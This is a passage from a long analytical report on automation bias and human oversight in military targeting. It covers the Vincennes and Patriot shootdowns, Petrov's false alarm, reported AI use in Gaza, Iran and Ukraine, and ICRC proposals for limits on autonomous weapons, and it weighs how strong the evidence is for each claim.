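Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that the inquiry blamed the operators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, it faulted a Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. However, a memo released by the US Department of Defense shows that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Nobody was disciplined. Blaming only the operators or only the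 machines is too simple, because an operator had to move the IFF set's search area by hand, and the captain's screen left out the number that best suggested an airliner. Carlucci announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and can launch interceptors automatically or on the crew's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted the computer when it was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, Patriots shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew (Fox News, *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*). In the third, a US fighter bombed the radar of a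 Patriot battery that was mistakenly tracking it.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British defence ministry published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado happened to meet them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without the aircrew knowing. The battery also could not easily ask anyone else, because its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

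The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised responding to generic threats more than recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the computer classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. By then the Army had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that when the false track appeared, the battalion ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was still in automatic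 mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If that account is right, the officers in effect decided to fire when they meant only to prepare for that decision.

The public summary of the Board's report gives no timings for either shootdown, and the full report is classified, so it is unclear how long the crews had. On the missing IFF replies, the Board found that Mode IV, the encrypted form that allied aircraft used, "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The crews therefore had to make up for a known fault in the little time they had. They also could not count on other units for help. The Board found that commanders tended to assume Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft were sharing and matching their tracks, when in practice a battery could be "very much alone".

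The Board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a different war. It would have been necessary against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With numbers like these, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. Had the computers mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, there would have been about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles. A crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong half the time. (The true rate of false tracks is not public.)

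But automation also worked well against the missiles it was designed to stop. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower procedure might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

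### What Hawley found about supervising automation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot in its early years. The Army asked him to investigate the human factors in the shootdowns, and he returned to them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that the Army had automated one task after another without working out what job remained for the crew. Crews mostly watched the system, but with little warning they could have only seconds to decide whether the computer had made a mistake.

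In Hawley's view, supervising such a system takes more expertise than operating a simpler one by hand. A supervisor has to know how the computer classifies tracks, which kinds it tends to get wrong, and what else is flying nearby. The Army mostly drilled soldiers to carry out the steps quickly and correctly. A crew trained this way could do everything in the manual and still have no basis for disputing the computer's classifications. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

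He based his conclusion on long experience and these few accidents. He had no comparable group of well-trained crews facing the same false tracks, so his work can't show how many shootdowns better training would prevent. But it helps explain why giving people more control may achieve little by itself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the authority to hold fire. Expertise is also hard to build and keep, because it takes years to develop and the Army regularly moves soldiers to other jobs.

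Crews have made similar errors more recently. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, pointed to insufficient training with the rest of the group and, on the ship, a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong).

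### Petrov and the Soviet false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. An American missile needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, but the leadership would have wanted much of that time for its own decision. By Petrov's account, he decided in about five minutes and reported a false alarm.

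He later gave several reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. Ground radars had also detected nothing, though this was weak evidence in the first minutes, when the missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

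The Soviet government published no inquiry comparable to Fogarty's. The story came out in the 1990s through interviews with Petrov and the recollections of Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning forces. The alarm is well attested, but the evidence for Petrov's reasoning is mostly what he said years later, and retellings have added to his account.

| Common version | What the accounts support |
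|---|---|
| Petrov refused to launch a counterattack | He had no authority to launch; his job was to judge the warning and report it |
| He knew that the alarm was false | He later said that he had put the chances at about even |
| The army punished him for disobeying | By his account, the reprimand was for failing to keep his log during the alarm |
| He alone prevented a nuclear war | His superiors would have had to decide, and nobody knows what they would have done |

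Petrov's doubt was reasonable, but it depended on a guess about how the other side would fight. An attacker might have opened with a few missiles aimed at command centres, so the small number reported did not rule out a real attack.

### Correct data, wrong data and outside knowledge

On the Vincennes, Rogers and his adviser took their colleagues' word for the aircraft's altitude instead of looking at the computer's correct reading. They did not see the correct data and reject it, so the case is poorly described as algorithm aversion or as the reverse of the Patriot cases. Training officers to trust their computers more would not have helped unless it also made them check the reading.

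The crew of the Vincennes and the crew that shot down the Tornado both took the lack of a reply as confirmation that the aircraft was hostile. The Airbus did not answer the radio, and the Tornado did not answer an IFF query. The lack of a reply would have been good evidence only if friendly or civilian aircraft nearly always replied, and they did not. The crews could have known this, at least in general terms, from the Gulf briefing and the earlier exercises with Mode IV.

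Petrov had reason to doubt the warning on his screen because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and it showed only five. The crew of the Vincennes also had outside knowledge, but nearly all of it pointed towards an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark a year earlier, and the crew had been warned of trouble around 4 July. Their standing orders also said that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. A crew that took this seriously could not be reassured by normal behaviour, so almost nothing the Airbus could do would have counted as evidence against an attack.

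More time would have helped in some of these cases. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Rogers, however, had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited over a minute, while the aircraft came more than eight miles closer. The tapes show the Airbus climbing by about 2,000 feet in that time, but nobody corrected the reports, and the delay introduced new errors. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it directing a gun battle. Part of this pressure resulted from his ship's own movements, since it had sailed north towards the gunboats after they fired on its helicopter and entered Iranian waters during the fight.

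When time is short, it is more useful for a commander to have one person check one decisive fact, such as altitude, than to have several people repeat what they have heard. Crowe made a similar suggestion, that a senior air-defence officer should confirm important reports, particularly those that change the tactical picture just before firing.

### Successes that nobody investigates

These cases cannot show how often human oversight works, because crews that correctly hold their fire are seldom investigated. Fogarty's team counted 150 occasions in the month before the shootdown when US ships in the region challenged an aircraft, of which 125 involved Iranian military aircraft and only two involved airliners. The report contains little about how crews decided not to shoot in the other cases, which would be more useful evidence of what good judgement looks like. One of the two challenges to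 airliners is on record largely because a British Airways flight obeyed the USS Halyburton's instruction to turn and nearly hit another airliner, and Dubai's controllers made a formal protest.

The same gap affects Petrov's case. He correctly judged the alarm to be false and, by his own account, left his log empty. If Votintsev had kept quiet, researchers would probably know nothing about it.

Hindsight distorts how people see the accidents that are investigated. A reader who knows that the aircraft was an Airbus picks out the climb and the Mode III code from everything else that was happening. A fair test is to ask how the crew should have interpreted the same clues if the aircraft had been an F-14. The Mode III code would have meant little, since military aircraft used it too, but the climb would still have been a reason to hesitate. Investigators can also be too lenient. In this case,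 the US armed forces were judging their own officers in a dispute with Iran, and they did not have the Airbus's flight recorders.

Even the Aegis tapes were incomplete. Investigators could not extract the data from the display consoles of Rogers, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer, so they had to rely on testimony about what those three had called up on their screens. Testimony was often wrong in ways that only the rest of the tapes revealed. The ship's air controller supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The Airbus actually passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, while falling to the sea.

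## Reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The Vincennes inquiry could compare the crew's memories with tapes, but outsiders have almost no such records of how people reviewed targets in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. They depend on journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous, and on what armies and companies say about their own conduct. A published official finding, wreckage or a named witness is easier to check. Anonymous testimony can still be true, and reporters usually know who their sources are, but readers can't judge what a source was in a position to see, and one source's testimony is no stronger when several outlets repeat it.

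### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that estimated who in Gaza belonged to an armed group. By their account, it learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, such as changing phones often, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a possible target. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

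People were involved in every later step. According to an opinion piece in Formosa Deportiva, intelligence officers approved the targets Lavender had marked and passed them to others, who launched the attacks. A separate program called Where's Daddy? tracked the suspects to their homes, so their families often died with them. One officer said he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and reviewed dozens a day. He thought he added nothing but a stamp of approval.

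Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. The officer may have had plenty of other work, but the number of targets alone did not force him to spend so little time on each. The testimony suggests that heavy demand for new targets and a belief that the software was good enough were the causes. If so, giving him more time would have changed little unless somebody had also told him what to check.

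According to +972, the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The officers said that Lavender could mistake a police officer, a militant's relative, or somebody using a phone that had once belonged to a militant for a militant. The check would catch nearly all such mistakes when the person was a woman, but hardly any when the person was a man.

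Lavender's claimed error rate is about 10%. The piece in Formosa Deportiva says the Israeli military conceded this figure, but *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) credits it to +972's reporting. In the original account, anonymous officers said an internal check of several hundred names found that Lavender was correct on about 90% of them. The military has not publicly confirmed such a test.

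Even if the test took place as described, the 10% is hard to interpret. Sampling error would be small, since a random sample of 300 names would put the true rate within about 3 or 4 percentage points of 10%. A bigger problem is that the checkers presumably relied on intelligence about the same people, which may have contained some of the same errors. The rate would also hold only for the cut-off in use at the time. If commanders later lowered the cut-off to get more targets, they would probably have added people with weaker evidence against them, and the share of errors would have risen. Applied to all 37,000 names, 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though nobody has shown how many people on the list Israeli forces attacked.

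In 2024, Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. According to Outlook India, the military says that people, not software, choose the targets, authorized officers approve them, and a commander decides whether to attack.

This denial and the officers' testimony agree that people approved each target. They conflict over whether an analyst had to build a case for a target or could accept the one Lavender supplied. A description of the procedure can't settle that, because an officer may sign the same form after looking for 20 seconds or for two hours.

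Some scholars doubt the account that officers approved targets on little more than a machine's score, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. In December 2024 the Post described a rule requiring analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction with two pieces of human-derived intelligence. If analysts had already gathered that evidence, the 20-second check could have been the last step of a longer review. But according to the Post's sources, the requirement fell to one piece at the start of the war, and some soldiers attacked without any. The reporting therefore gives reason to doubt that the 20-second check was the whole procedure in every case, but it also supports the claim that checking became weaker.

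One Israeli soldier defended relying on Lavender, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger distort judgement. But people, possibly in the same state of mind, chose Lavender's cut-off and the limit on civilian deaths. According to the officers, that limit was as high as 20 for one suspected junior fighter.

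It is still unclear how common the 20-second check was, how many attacks relied on a score alone, and how often officers rejected a name. The Israeli military presumably has records relevant to all three questions, but it has not published them.

### What Maven and Claude did in the Iran war

The United States began its air war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. Maven ran Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, and helped generate and rank targets, according to War on the Rocks. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that hours before the attack, President Trump had declared that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools.

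Reports seldom separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of Maven. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces attacked more than 3,000 targets using intelligence Claude had gathered. "Gathered" could mean that Claude summarised a few intercepted messages about a site, leaving most of the reasoning to analysts, or that it helped put the site on the target list, leaving analysts to check a conclusion. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. A refusal in those terms would not rule out this use, because Maven is a decision-support system.

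More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that the software generated "hundreds of strike coordinates" in that time. That is fewer than the number of targets, so planners may have taken many of the targets from older lists. None of these reports gives the number of people who reviewed the targets, the time they spent on each, or the number they rejected.

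In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list, which included assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review, whose account Zee News relays from Bloomberg in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some of the hours saved had probably been spent copying data between systems, and cutting that work does no harm. But deciding whether a target serves the objectives takes judgement, and this account is one of the few concrete signs that the time for judgement shrank as well.

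*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI helped his personnel process vast quantities of information and that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Cooper would know how the command worked, but he is also answerable for it. Even if he is right that humans had final authority, an officer can have that authority without knowing that the intelligence on a target is ten years old.

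### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't possess. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and the U.S. government has not yet publicly accepted responsibility.

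The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not published it. They described a series of smaller failures, including heavy reliance on AI. Other outlets mostly repeat Bloomberg's report.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By the time of the attack it had its own walls, entrances and playground, and satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade. An intelligence analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article in The Decoder, identifies the analyst's missed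 note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures in the investigators' account.

This database error arose before the war and can be explained without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the US government said the causes included old maps and a database that listed the embassy's previous address. In the Minab case, AI may have affected whether anyone caught the mistake. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials interviewed by Bloomberg who said some Central Command personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the staff made an omission error like those in the flight experiments, where people missed events because the computer gave no warning.

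Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weak intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement fits the officials' account fairly well. If the software was never meant to detect old intelligence and the staff assumed it would, each side could have left the check to the other. Palantir later added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and an unnamed source said they had already found some anomalies. The new functions make the same mistake less likely, but they also give officers a better reason to assume that the software has checked the data.

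The officials also blamed staff cuts. The Pentagon had reduced its civilian harm mitigation teams, whose members map where civilians are and propose ways to attack that endanger them less. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. One of them might have asked whether anybody had looked at the place recently. A fixed site like this should have been easy to review in advance, with a last check for recent changes, but the final check in Minab missed changes that were years old.

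Earlier, in March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike. Human error and the software's role are less at odds than the headline suggests, because a planner who relies on software for a check it doesn't perform has made a human error that the software made easier.

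No published inquiry has established what part AI played in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision, but did not claim to have seen the file. EconoTimes also says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, but the other accounts of Bloomberg's reporting don't include that claim. The New Indian Express cautions that the available evidence does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

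A UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The conclusion concerns the strike's legality, and press accounts of it do not mention any finding about the software.

According to Military Times, the central question in the inquiries is whether a human verified the accuracy of the target. To answer it, investigators would have to know what the officer who approved the site saw on the screen, including the date of the latest image. War on the Rocks notes that the review of a mistaken US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. It warns that such a review would be impossible with AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. There is a record of the missed 2019 note because an analyst typed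 it, but investigators will be able to trace Maven's part in the failure only if the system recorded what it showed and to whom.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead people before they use a targeting system. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept it.

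*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet) gives the fullest summary of how the error arose. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied information about the ship's manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation.

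Accounts differ on the analyst's role. Engadget, quoting CNN, reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence. The Indian Express reports in *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* that the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of material. If so, the analyst had the evidence at hand and could have compared it with the answer. In Engadget's account, the chatbot may have drawn on documents the analyst had never opened, and the analyst would have had to find them before checking the answer.

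The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Readers are likely to question an answer if the analyst says it came from a chatbot, but they treat it like any other report once it has the layout of an official one. Keating calls the incident a seeming textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the commanders who prepared to board the ship apparently didn't know they were relying on automated advice. Training them to distrust AI would not have helped unless the report had been marked as involving AI.

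Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been intelligence officers who didn't ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Her first point is a fair reason not to treat the whole episode as new, since a careless analyst could have misread a manifest without a chatbot, though the result might have looked less polished.

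People caught the error, but nobody has said publicly who they were or what made them look again. The reason matters because a second check required before any boarding would be a safeguard that worked, though late, while an officer's chance curiosity would be luck. The incident is also weak evidence that reviewers would catch a similar mistake in an ordinary target nomination, because a plan to board a Chinese ship attracts senior attention that a plan to hit one warehouse among a thousand targets does not.

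All of this comes from anonymous sources. Four of them told CNN about the preparations, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says two of the four described the armed personnel and the aircraft. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The planned operation was a boarding, and nobody knows how China would have responded.

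When The Daily Beast asked about the incident for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, the Defense Department declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said it was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Officials who spoke to CNN said there was no single standard for checking what AI tools produce, and one said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. These statements could all be true, since a department can be committed to verification and still leave each office to work out how to do it. According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources also said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and some intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster.

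### The drone over Zaporizhzhia

The reports from Ukraine concern a weapon that may have chosen its own target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders and drone experts told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and that once it was close, software chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. Earlier drones on both sides used AI only for the "last mile", after a remote pilot had selected the target.

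The physical evidence is better in Ukraine than in Gaza or Iran. Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two drones that had not exploded, and the Times photographed the small computers inside. The chip company Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its Jetson Orin, a module it sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars. It does not sell the module in Russia but says resellers offer it widely. Nvidia's confirmation identifies only the hardware, and a Jetson can steer by landmarks, recognise a tank or do both, depending on its software.

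The drones also had no antennas, and according to dev.ua they flew in a group and gave off no radio signals. That makes remote control by radio unlikely, but it doesn't show that the software chose the target. As Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a drone without antennas could follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates.

The claim that the software chose the target therefore depends mostly on what was stored on the module. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted. They said it held terrain images, which let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. If the officials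 have read the code correctly, it is strong evidence about how the drones worked. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and independent experts would need the code itself to confirm the officials' reading.

It is also uncertain which drone the module came from. Kramer reports an analysis of debris "from this attack and others". The Insider, in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, reports that the computers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The two modules that reporters saw came from drones that had not exploded, so neither was from the drone that killed the three people. Investigators may have found a matching part in that drone's wreckage, or inferred that it carried one because it was similar to the others. Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

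Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that if such a system was used, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. Some later reports left out this condition. Bondar also called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

If the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the three people died because the drone, apparently heading for something else, failed to get round a building, and not because software mistook them for a target. A pilot watching through its camera might have steered clear of the wall or broken off the attack when people came into view. The pilot might equally have carried on and hit the propane tanks, because people had already decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials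 say that Russia has been testing these drones on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, and Kramer found no clear reason for the choice. More human oversight would not protect civilians from an operator who means to strike a civilian object.

The case is also hard to classify under the text that governments negotiated in Geneva. The chair's explanation excluded weapons when planners had themselves picked out a specific group of targets. A Russian official could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station are such a group. A critic could reply that the planners named a place and a class of object and left the drone to choose between the objects.

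Both sides have practical reasons to make their drones more autonomous, because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and pilots have become prime targets. Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, its recently removed defence minister. Some experts told Kramer that such weapons could be safer than artillery shells or unguided bombs, which cannot detect what they will hit. That comparison is reasonable for a weapon that calls off its attack when it detects a person, but nobody has reported that the drones in Zaporizhzhia could do this.

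### How well the evidence supports each claim

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Officers spent 20 seconds on a Lavender target | One anonymous officer | How typical this was |
| About 10% of Lavender's targets were wrong | Anonymous testimony about an internal test | How the testers established the truth |
| Lavender was only a database for analysts | Statement by the Israeli military | Whether officers treated its output as a target list |
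| US forces hit over 1,000 Iranian targets in a day | Unnamed officials, in many reports | What counts as one target |
| Humans had the final say in Iran | Named official, about his own command | What they checked |
| A US missile hit the Minab school | Physical evidence | Why the final check failed |
| Reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike | Anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry | How much it contributed |
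| Palantir's software was not at fault | Company statement | What Maven showed to staff |
| A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo | Anonymous sources | What the ship carried, and who caught the error |
| Russian drones carried Nvidia computers | Physical evidence, confirmed by the company | Whether the drone of 6 July had one |
| Software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia | Named and unnamed Ukrainian officials and experts, from recovered code | Independent confirmation |

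Nearly all the evidence about how officers review targets is testimony, while the physical evidence concerns weapons. This is partly because anyone on the ground can photograph missile fragments, but an officer's review leaves at most an entry in a log that the armed forces control. Journalists can therefore establish within days who fired a missile and still not know, eight months later, whether anybody checked the target.

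### What a count of targets leaves out

Since the records of reviews are secret, commentators often use the number of targets as a substitute. That number doesn't show how long each review took, because reviewers could have started long before the attack. Suppose 1,000 targets were struck in one day. Forty reviewers working eight hours a day for ten days before the war could have spent more than three hours on each target. Six reviewers who had to do it all in one 16-hour day would have had less than six minutes for each.

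The counts also measure different things. Lavender's 37,000 were people the software had marked, many of whom may never have been attacked. Maven's hundreds were sets of coordinates. The thousand in Iran were targets that US forces hit, and one target can be a single launcher or a compound with several buildings. Dividing the hours in a day by any of these numbers does not measure how long an officer looked at a screen.

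A count of strikes also leaves out the nominations that reviewers rejected. If US officers approved 1,000 of 1,010 nominated targets, either the list was excellent or they hardly checked it. Approving 1,000 of 3,000 could mean that they reviewed the list carefully, or that they were short of missiles and dropped the lowest-ranked targets. An outsider would need to know both the number of rejections and the reasons for them to judge how careful the review was.

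No one can work out an error rate from the mistakes that became public. One school among more than 1,000 targets is about 0.1%, but this is a minimum. The Minab strike became known because so many children died in a building that was plainly a school. A strike on an empty warehouse that the army had left years before would also be a mistake, but it would probably be recorded as a success.

If the armed forces published the size of the staff and the time they had, readers could tell whether a proper review was possible, but not whether one took place. A reviewer with a recent satellite image of the Minab site might have noticed the playground in six minutes, but would still have approved the site after three hours spent reading only the old database entry.

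## Limiting and stopping autonomous weapons

The user of an autonomous weapon has to review its possible attacks before activating it, because the weapon then attacks without presenting each target for approval. The user can still exercise judgement, but has to judge a whole range of possible strikes at once, which is practical only if limits keep that range small.

### Judging every possible strike beforehand

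According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful. This covers whoever or whatever might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Commanders must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee, such as the end of a curfew.

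The ICRC's view depends partly on when an attack begins. Lawyers dispute whether it begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because a human has to make the legal assessment and the weapon needs no human after that. It finds support in the CCW's rules on mines, where several duties that usually apply to attacks start when someone lays the mine.

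According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate reminded the Geneva meeting that the legal standard for commanders is prospective and does not demand perfect prediction. Commanders must still know their weapon, however. The ICRC argues that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing which objects besides its intended target could trigger it would itself be an indiscriminate attack.

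A planner could start by asking what in the area might match the weapon's target description, who might be near each match, and how both could change before the weapon switches off. If an answer is unacceptable or unknown, the planner tightens a limit and asks again. The crew of a warship on the open sea can answer these questions quickly, because very little else flies straight at a ship as fast as a missile does. A planner probably can't answer them for a weapon that will be active over a city district for six hours.

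### Six limits and how they fail

The Geneva drafts list most of the limits below, although the ICRC noted that they set no maximum area or time.

| Limit | What the designer builds | What the commander sets |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Sensors, and profiles of the objects they can match | Which profiles are active |
| Area | Navigation, and a boundary beyond which the weapon cannot fire | The boundary, and any protected places inside it |
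| Duration | A timer that disarms the weapon | Start and end times |
| Number of engagements | A counter that disarms the weapon | A maximum for each weapon and for the whole operation |
| Presence of civilians | Sensors that hold fire when they detect people nearby | The place and hour of use, barriers and warnings |
| Changes to the mission | Software that locks the settings after activation | What the weapon may adjust by itself, such as its route |

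A target profile is a description that sensors can match, such as the heat of an engine or the outline of a hull. It fails when something civilian also matches. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to recognise a type of military submarine, but a weapon built to attack the utility trucks that soldiers use could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. An enemy can also mislead the sensors with decoys. Restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposed in Geneva, would remove many of these errors, though even a tank can be a bad target, for instance when its crew are surrendering.

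The limit on area is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, a weapon can cross the boundary while its computer still calculates that it is inside. A designer can add a second way of finding position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, and program the weapon to disarm itself when the two disagree. The boundary can also be in the wrong place if the commander drew it on a map that leaves out a new housing estate.

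Timers on autonomous weapons rarely fail mechanically, but people move while a timer runs, so a street that was empty at activation may be full two hours later. Under US Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator. This rule is sensible, but it helps only if the commander chose a short enough time.

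A cap on engagements applies to each weapon, so a commander who launches fifty weapons, each capped at one engagement, has authorised fifty attacks. The operation as a whole therefore also needs a cap on engagements. The ICRC, which wanted this limit restored to the Geneva text, argued that it gives useful, concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and does not duplicate the other limits.

Excluding civilians is the most effective of the six limits when it works, and forces already rely on it for most existing autonomous weapons. Sensors are a poor substitute because they cannot detect a family indoors. Proportionality is also hard to judge in advance. A tank in a field and the same tank beside a clinic match the same target profile, but the expected civilian harm is much greater beside the clinic. The commander does not know at activation which one the weapon will find, and therefore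 has to choose a place where a strike on any match would be acceptable.

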